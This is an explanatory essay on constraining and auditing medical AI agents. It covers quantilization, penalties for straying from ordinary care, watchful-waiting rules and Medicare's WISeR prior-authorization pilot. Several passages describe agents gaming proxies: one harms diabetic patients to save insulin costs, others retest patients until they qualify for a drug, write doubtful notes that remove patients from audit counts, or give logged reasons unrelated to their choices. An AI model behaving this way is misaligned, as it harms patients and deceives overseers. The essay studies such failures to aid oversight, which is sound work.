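If doctors' plans cause some unforeseen disaster in 1 patient in 1,000, an agent with a q of 10% causes it in at most 1 in 100. With a q of 1%, the limit is 1 in 10, so harder optimisation weakens the guarantee. An agent that maximised the score would have no such limit.

The bound is useful only when doctors rarely cause the harm in question. Suppose that of 100 doctors who see the tired 75-year-old, 60 would wait and 40 would mistakenly prescribe levothyroxine. A quantilizer with a q of 0.4 that ranks plans by the chance of a normal TSH would always prescribe it. The bound allows this, since the doctors' 40% rate divided by 0.4 is 100%.

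*When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Doctors often overdiagnose, but they can't see overdiagnosis in any single patient, so a score based on medical records probably won't penalise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more general question of where a trusted distribution comes from. For a medical agent, one answer is to learn only from doctors who seldom order low-value care, though that would leave fewer examples of rare diseases.

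The guarantee also weakens over a long treatment. If the agent picks from the top half of doctors' choices at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it was among doctors. The agent should therefore choose between whole treatment plans rather than individual steps where it can.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how hard an agent optimises would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. This objection is strong for research, where the best idea may be one nobody has tried. It matters less for renewing prescriptions or adjusting common drugs, because an agent that does what good doctors do would already be useful.

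### Staying close to a base policy

Another way to use doctors' behaviour is to let the agent depart from it but charge a price for doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues start with a base policy, such as ordinary care, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Optimising the proxy can break the correlation, because it takes the agent into situations that the base policy seldom reaches. They prove this lower bound on the true improvement:

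true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. χ² measures how different the agent's mix of patient states and actions is from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, then the true gain is at least 0.25. If the agent strays further and χ² rises to 1, the bound falls to about −0.13, so the patient could be worse off. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ².

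They tested this on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward represented the patient's health, while the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs with the best penalty setting for each method. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
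| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty for different actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty for different patient states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the agent saved money on insulin but severely harmed patients. Penalising unusual actions prevented most of the harm, but left patients no better off than the base policy did. This is because giving slightly less insulin looks almost normal at each step, even as the shortfall adds up and pushes glucose far outside the healthy range. Including the patient's state in the penalty solved this problem and achieved about 86% of the possible improvement.

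This result suggests that measuring safety by how often an agent agrees with doctors can be misleading, since an agent could agree almost exactly at every step and still bring the patient to a state that a doctor never would. The method also has limitations. Choosing the best penalty setting required the true reward, which developers don't have outside a simulator. The bound also compares the agent only with the base policy, so if ordinary care includes a lot of needless levothyroxine, staying close to it preserves the overtreatment.

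### Side effects and steps that can't be undone

A side-effect penalty discourages the agent from changing things that its goal doesn't mention. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, the agent has several other goals besides its main one, and pays for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty = λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(waiting)|

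Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In medicine, the other goals might include preserving kidney function and keeping the patient able to live at home. The agent would then lose points for giving a drug that lowered blood pressure but damaged the kidneys, even if its main goal didn't include kidney function.

The formula is flawed for medicine because the vertical bars make improvements count as much as losses. An antibiotic that saves a patient's kidneys would receive a large penalty. A medical version should count only losses compared with waiting. Even then, someone has to choose the list of goals, and a harm that none of those goals captures adds no penalty.

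Irreversible steps should carry an extra penalty because waiting can reveal whether they are necessary. Suppose that 20 of 100 small lumps will grow. Removing a growing lump now gains the patient 30 points of health, and removing it in six months gains 27. Removing a harmless one loses the patient 5 points. Operating on all 100 patients now gains 200 points in total. Monitoring them for six months and operating on the 20 whose lumps grow gains 540, or 440 if the worry and extra scans take one point from each patient. Operating immediately passes a simple test of benefit against harm, even though waiting gains more than twice as much.

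It isn't always clear which steps are reversible. A patient can stop taking a tablet but can't forget that a scan found something, so a scan should carry part of the penalty for irreversible steps. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, as when a burst appendix goes untreated.

### Waiting as the default

Each of these methods still lets the agent act on a weak estimate of benefit. A default of watchful waiting puts the burden of proof on action. The agent acts only if:

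estimated gain over waiting − k × standard error > m

The standard error measures uncertainty, k sets how cautious the agent is, and m is the smallest gain worth having. Levothyroxine fails this test as a treatment for the woman's tiredness, because even the most favourable estimate from the TRUST trial was far below the smallest improvement that matters to patients.

The default has to change when delay is dangerous. A patient with suspected sepsis needs antibiotics before anyone can be sure of the diagnosis, and the rule permits giving them only if the expected gain accounts for the harm of waiting and k is small. A high burden of proof would also block treatment for rare diseases that nobody has studied in large trials. Since the most dangerous errors in the NOHARM benchmark were mostly omissions, a developer should set m and k separately for each kind of problem.

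The agent should also be able to choose waiting as an action with a date. An order such as "Repeat TSH on 5 March" gives it something definite to do, and software can raise an alarm if nobody carries out the order. An agent that can only prescribe a drug or do nothing is more likely to choose badly.

When the agent can't meet the burden of proof but the stakes are high, it should refer the case to a clinician and give its reasons. Referrals need their own threshold, though, because the work adds up across many patients. If an agent looks after a million people and refers 2% of them each month, clinicians have 20,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours of work a month, enough for about 20 full-time doctors. Those doctors might also order the tests that the agent had avoided.

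### A complete rule for the tired 75-year-old

The woman has a TSH of 5.2, a normal thyroxine level and no diagnosis. The rule below is an illustration, and specialists would have to approve its numbers and time limits before anyone used it. Software outside the language model would enforce it, and the agent would get no credit for lowering her TSH.

| Clause | Rule | Does the reference range supply it? |
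|---|---|---|
| Reason to test | Measure TSH for a relevant symptom, a drug that affects the thyroid or known thyroid disease, but not as routine | No |
| Trigger for a repeat | If TSH is above 4.0 and thyroxine is in range, repeat both once after three months | Yes, the ordinary adult range |
| Age-adjusted limit | If the repeat TSH is 5.6 or below, end thyroid follow-up. If it is above 5.6 but below 10, test again after a year | Yes, a range for her age group |
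| Treatment threshold | Don't propose levothyroxine unless TSH is at least 10 on two tests. Then refer her to a doctor, who decides | No |
| Ceiling | If a doctor prescribes it, change the dose by at most 25 micrograms every six weeks, and ask the doctor to reduce it if TSH falls below 0.4 | Only the 0.4 |
| Patient's wishes | Ask what she wants. She can refuse any test or drug. A request for levothyroxine below the threshold goes to a doctor | No |
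| Exceptions | Refer her promptly if thyroxine is low, or if she has pituitary disease or past thyroid surgery. Treat confusion with a low body temperature as an emergency | Only the limit for thyroxine |
| Stopping date | End the yearly tests after two years if TSH is stable. If a doctor started the drug for tiredness, ask them to review stopping it after six months without improvement | No |

The age-adjusted limit is the most debatable of the numbers taken from a range. The 5.6 limit comes from the Japanese study of people aged 65 to 84, while the French formula would give 7.5 at her age. *Thyrotropin reference interval in older adults* attributes such differences mainly to the mix of people in each study. The lower limit is safer here because exceeding it leads only to another test. It also means that someone at 7.2 is tested again, which is sensible given the risks reported in *Revisiting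 the TSH range in older adults*. At 7.0 and above, the odds of small brain bleeds were about four times as high and the odds of muscle loss about three times as high, though both estimates were very uncertain.

The treatment threshold of 10 comes from the Chinese guideline, because normal ranges contain no information about the effects of levothyroxine. The stopping date comes from advice about younger adults, the closest guidance available.

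For this patient, the agent books one repeat test in three months and meanwhile looks for other causes of her tiredness. If her second TSH is 4.8, the agent ends the thyroid follow-up and tells her why. If it is 6.3, she has another test in a year and still gets no drug. If she asks for levothyroxine anyway, the agent explains the evidence against it and passes her request to her doctor without recommending it.

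## How can anyone check that an agent is holding back for the right reasons?

An agent that follows the rule for the tired 75-year-old won't propose levothyroxine at a TSH of 5.2. But an agent that knew nothing about thyroid disease wouldn't propose it either, nor would one whose owner had told it to save money. An auditor who sees only that the patient got no prescription can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

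Mistakes of this kind are also slow to appear. A needless scan leaves an order, an image and a bill, but a scan the agent didn't order leaves none of these, whether or not the patient needed it. If the patient did need it, the mistake may not appear until they turn up with advanced cancer two years later, perhaps at another hospital.

### Changing one detail at a time

The easiest check happens before the agent sees any patients. An auditor writes a realistic case, asks specialists what the agent should do, then changes one detail and asks again. The agent answers both versions many times, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. The auditor then compares how often the agent's action changed with how often it should have.

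| Detail that changes | Should the agent's action change? | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| TSH rises from 3.9 to 4.1 | Only from no follow-up to a repeat test | If it prescribes at 4.1, it treats the flag |
| The laboratory prints an upper limit of 6.0 instead of 4.0, and TSH stays at 5.2 | No, because the clinic's rule has its own limits | It follows whatever range is on the page |
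| Thyroxine falls from normal to low, and TSH stays at 5.2 | Yes, to a prompt referral | It doesn't know what low thyroxine means |
| The clinic adds a savings target, and thyroxine is low in both versions | No, she needs the referral either way | It is cutting costs |

A limit has to fall somewhere, so the agent can reasonably book a repeat test for a patient with a TSH of 4.1 and not for one with 3.9. But the two patients are nearly identical, so its estimate of how much levothyroxine would help should barely change between them. If the estimate jumps, the agent is basing it on which side of the limit the result falls rather than on the patient's condition.

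The Choosing Wisely study of chatbots also used matched scenarios. But auditors can only test the situations they think of, and a developer that trains its agent on similar cases could get a good score without making the agent safer for patients.

### Finding the agent's cut-off in patient records

Once patients are using the agent, an auditor can use its records to find the TSH level at which it starts prescribing levothyroxine. The auditor groups patients into narrow bands of TSH and plots the share in each band who start the drug. If the clinic's threshold is 10, the share should jump at 10. A jump at 4.0 would mean that the agent was prescribing because the laboratory had flagged the result.

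The same plot can show whether the treatment helps. Patients at 9.8 and 10.2 are very similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the drug. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and its basic formula is:

effect of treatment = jump in outcome / jump in treatment

Suppose levothyroxine use jumps from 5% to 60% at the threshold, and hospital admissions for an irregular heartbeat jump from 4.0% to 5.1%. Dividing the 1.1-point rise in admissions by the 55-point rise in use gives two extra admissions per 100 patients who took the drug because of the threshold. This result applies only to patients near the threshold.

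In 2010 the economist Douglas Almond and colleagues used this design to study US newborns. Hospitals often give extra care to babies under 1,500 grams. Babies just under that weight were about one percentage point less likely to die in their first year than slightly heavier ones. Alan Barreca and colleagues later pointed out that recorded weights cluster at round numbers, including 1,500 itself. When they left out the babies closest to the limit, the apparent benefit shrank considerably.

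Clustering can also reveal manipulation, a realistic worry given the repeated growth hormone tests and the cyclists who aimed for a haematocrit just under 50%. If 200 patients have a TSH between 9.5 and 9.9, slightly fewer should have one between 10.0 and 10.4. A count of 350 would suggest that the agent had retested people until they qualified for the drug. An agent that loses points for treating people might instead produce too many readings just below 10. The auditor should look for the same bunching in diagnoses, and compare both with the clinic's records from before it used the agent, since doctors and nurses round numbers too.

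### Counting needless services

Auditors can also count services that doctors should usually avoid, such as a scan for new back pain without warning signs like fever or leg weakness. It is better to divide this count by the number of patients with new back pain and no warning signs than by the total number of back scans. Suppose an agent orders 100 back scans in a year, 40 of them needless. If it orders 40 needless scans again the next year but 100 more justified ones, the needless share of scans falls from 40% to 20%, although just as many people had a scan they didn't need. Dividing by patients can still mislead if the agent writes the notes, because recording a doubtful "leg weakness" removes a patient from the count.

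The measured rate of needless care also depends on how it is defined. Aaron Schwartz and colleagues looked for 26 low-value services in Medicare claims from 2009. They found that 42% of patients had received at least one under broad definitions, and 25% under narrow definitions meant to exclude any justified use. An auditor should report results under both definitions, because the broad one includes some useful care and the narrow one misses some waste.

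### Rating decisions, including decisions not to act

Checking an agent's decisions against a list of low-value services doesn't reveal necessary tests that the agent left out. To find those, experts have to rate individual decisions. In the best-known method, which RAND and UCLA developed in the 1980s, each member of a panel scores an action from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means inappropriate and 7 to 9 means appropriate. The members rate alone, discuss their disagreements and rate again.

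To include decisions not to act, the auditor has to sample visits instead of orders. For each visit, other doctors list everything a careful clinician might have considered. The panel then rates the whole list without knowing what the agent did or how the patient fared, because a missing test looks like a blunder to anyone who knows the patient later had cancer.

A sample of this kind can't rule out rare serious omissions. If the panel finds none in 300 visits, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of visits). At that rate, an agent handling a million visits a year would make 10,000 serious omissions.

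### How many patients does a trial need?

To find out whether an agent's restraint is safe, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, which they can do by randomising patients or clinics. A health system that plans to use the agent everywhere can introduce it at a few clinics at a time, in random order. Researchers can use the clinics still waiting to see what would have changed anyway, for instance because of a new guideline.

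Suppose that clinics initially miss a serious disease in 2 of every 1,000 patients with a new complaint, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 3 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs n patients:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.003, n is about 39,000. If the researchers randomise whole clinics, they need more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.001 between outcomes at the same clinic, the number rises by half, to about 59,000 patients in each group.

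A trial needs only about 1,250 patients per group to detect a fall in needless testing from 30% to 25%. Each group would be expected to have two or three missed diagnoses, so the trial would have almost no chance of detecting a rise in missed disease. The developer could still truthfully announce that the agent had cut needless tests with no significant rise in missed disease.

Deaths and cancers found at an advanced stage are better measures of missed disease than the total number of cancers, because extra tests lead to overdiagnosis.

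### What the agent must log

Most of these checks depend on good records. An agent can't log everything it didn't do, so it needs fixed rules for when to make an entry. It makes sense to require one when a result falls outside a limit, when a new symptom appears, and whenever the agent rejects an option or request. An entry for the 75-year-old might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
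| Result | TSH 5.2 mIU/L, thyroxine in range, with the laboratory and method |
| Limits and version | Adult range of 0.4 to 4.0, from version 3 of the clinic's thyroid rule |
| Alternatives considered | Levothyroxine now, a repeat test in three months, no follow-up |
| Estimated benefit and harm of the drug | No expected improvement in tiredness, some risk of overtreatment |
| Reason for not prescribing | TSH below 10 and no expected benefit |
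| What would change the decision | Low thyroxine, or a TSH of at least 10 on two tests |
| Next step | Repeat test on 5 March |

The log should also identify the model and the instructions it had at the time, including any about cost. Separate software should store the entries so that the agent can't edit them.

The agent's stated reason deserves the least trust, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. Paired cases can test the stated reason. If the agent logs that it didn't refer a patient because her TSH was below 10, it should refer her in a version of the case with two readings of 11.

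### Who audits, and who pays?

An agent's developer knows it best but may lose customers by publishing bad results. A clinic that earns money from tests has little reason to look for unnecessary ones, and an insurer has little reason to look for tests that were needed but never done. A US government programme shows how much payment terms matter.

Medicare insures Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors seldom needed approval before treating someone. Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that less than 1% of spending on doctors' services and outpatient care required such approval in 2023.

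In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient and face a review before Medicare pays. One technology company in each state handles the reviews. Its AI may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The companies earn money by holding care back, although their AI doesn't choose treatments as a medical AI agent would.

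### How WISeR pays for refusals

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), each refusal that stands earns the company 25% of what Medicare would typically have paid, after a deduction for the share of claims that Medicare already refused before the pilot. If the typical payment is $1,000 and Medicare used to refuse 3% of such claims, the company earns $242.50 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. CMS also scores each company on quality, but the worst score cuts the payment by only 10%, to about $218.

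The company gets nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and it must return its payment after a successful appeal. It therefore earns money from refusals that nobody overturns. Many of these may be correct, but others may stand because a busy doctor or a sick patient gave up.

Doctors qualify for an exemption if they submit at least ten requests and the company approves at least 90% of them. This spares careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but ten requests are too few to identify them reliably. A doctor whose requests each have an 85% chance of approval would qualify 54% of the time. The company also has a conflict of interest. Its decisions determine who becomes exempt, and it can't make money by refusing an exempt doctor's requests.

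CMS has a reasonable defence. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, so careless refusals can lose it money. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and can withhold payment or remove a company. Needless procedures can injure patients as well as waste money, and PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* quotes Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre behind the pilot, as arguing that Americans shouldn't accept paying for care that isn't clinically appropriate.

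### What WISeR has done so far

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published an early evaluation in *JAMA* in October 2026 that used electronic health records to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed in months four to six. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes.

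| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

The last row covers services that needed no approval, so a large fall there would have suggested some other cause. The difference in that row was a relative fall of about 7%. It wasn't statistically significant, but the pilot may not explain the whole drop in the other services. However, the records include patients outside Medicare, which could hide part of the pilot's effect.

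Neprash says the study can't yet answer "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Researchers can't answer that by counting services, but they could check whether refused patients later needed surgery, stronger painkillers or emergency care, and a panel could rate a sample of refused requests. In its original plans for the pilot, CMS listed several such outcomes that it might monitor and promised an independent evaluation.

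Most other evidence comes from complaints and leaked or released records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's documents and published about 1,000 pages. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as evidence of widespread delays and denials. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix Health, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

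Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. More than half of the requests that weren't approved at first were therefore approved later. Physicians may have been correcting a system that was too strict, or the AI may have been passing them the difficult cases as intended.

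The delays are easier to judge. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. CMS also questioned Virtix's "denial patterns", but Hanson notes that the agency's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

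Some patients believe they did. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former climber in Seattle whose spinal condition makes standing painful. His doctors asked three times for an injection that was part of a planned procedure, and were refused each time.

Some of these services are overused, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the companies are wrong. To judge the refusals, outsiders need detailed data on the decisions, which has been hard to get. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals, two referred its questions to CMS. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter in which House Democrats asked CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, appeals and waiting times.

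### Payments that push the other way

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors a fee for each service, which rewards doing more. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs* that under this arrangement AI is more likely to raise total spending than to slow it, even if it improves care. Caroline Pearson, who leads an institute that evaluates health technology, explains how this happens in an interview with Shryock (2026), *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*. Fees generally reflect a clinician's time, but software can repeat a service very cheaply, so a provider can bill for it many more times. Pearson says this is already happening with remote patient monitoring.

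In the $1,000 example, the clinic earns its fee if the procedure goes ahead, and the WISeR company earns $242.50 if it doesn't. Neither payment depends directly on whether the patient needed the procedure. If a clinic bought an agent to increase its income and an insurer bought one to cut its costs, both agents could use the same model, yet the clinic's could recommend unnecessary procedures while the insurer's could deny necessary ones.

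An alternative is to pay for results. Medicare's new ACCESS model pays technology companies for managing chronic conditions if their patients reach set outcomes. This is an improvement if patients care about those outcomes. But if the outcomes are numbers such as blood pressure, a company could earn its fee by adding drugs until the number reached the target, much as dialysis clinics once did with haemoglobin.

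A fixed fee is safer for audits. Hanson notes that the regional contractors who normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. A health system could pay an auditor the same way, choose the auditor without the developer's involvement, and require it to report needless care and missed care together.

The person reading the agent's advice should also be able to see whose interests it serves. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that AI that does everything possible for every patient would bankrupt the system, while AI that puts cost first would revive talk of "death panels". *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports Wachter's proposal to show clinicians several options and the trade-offs of each. An agent that logs its alternatives would already have most of this information.

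### What device law requires

Device regulators already require some monitoring, but they designed it to catch serious harm. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices. A missed cancer could count as a serious injury if somebody connected it with the agent, but needless TSH tests would not, no matter how many the agent ordered. Wellness products fall outside these rules.

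European law requires more. Manufacturers must collect data on a device's safety and performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write periodic safety reports, which include, where practicable, how often people use the device. A regulator could read "performance" to include needless tests and treatment, but the law doesn't require manufacturers to measure either. A developer can therefore comply in both places without counting overuse.

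The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers to keep automatic logs for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but this rule doesn't apply to those devices yet. Developers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A developer that kept logs for only six months would delete the record of a January decision in July, before many missed cancers are found.
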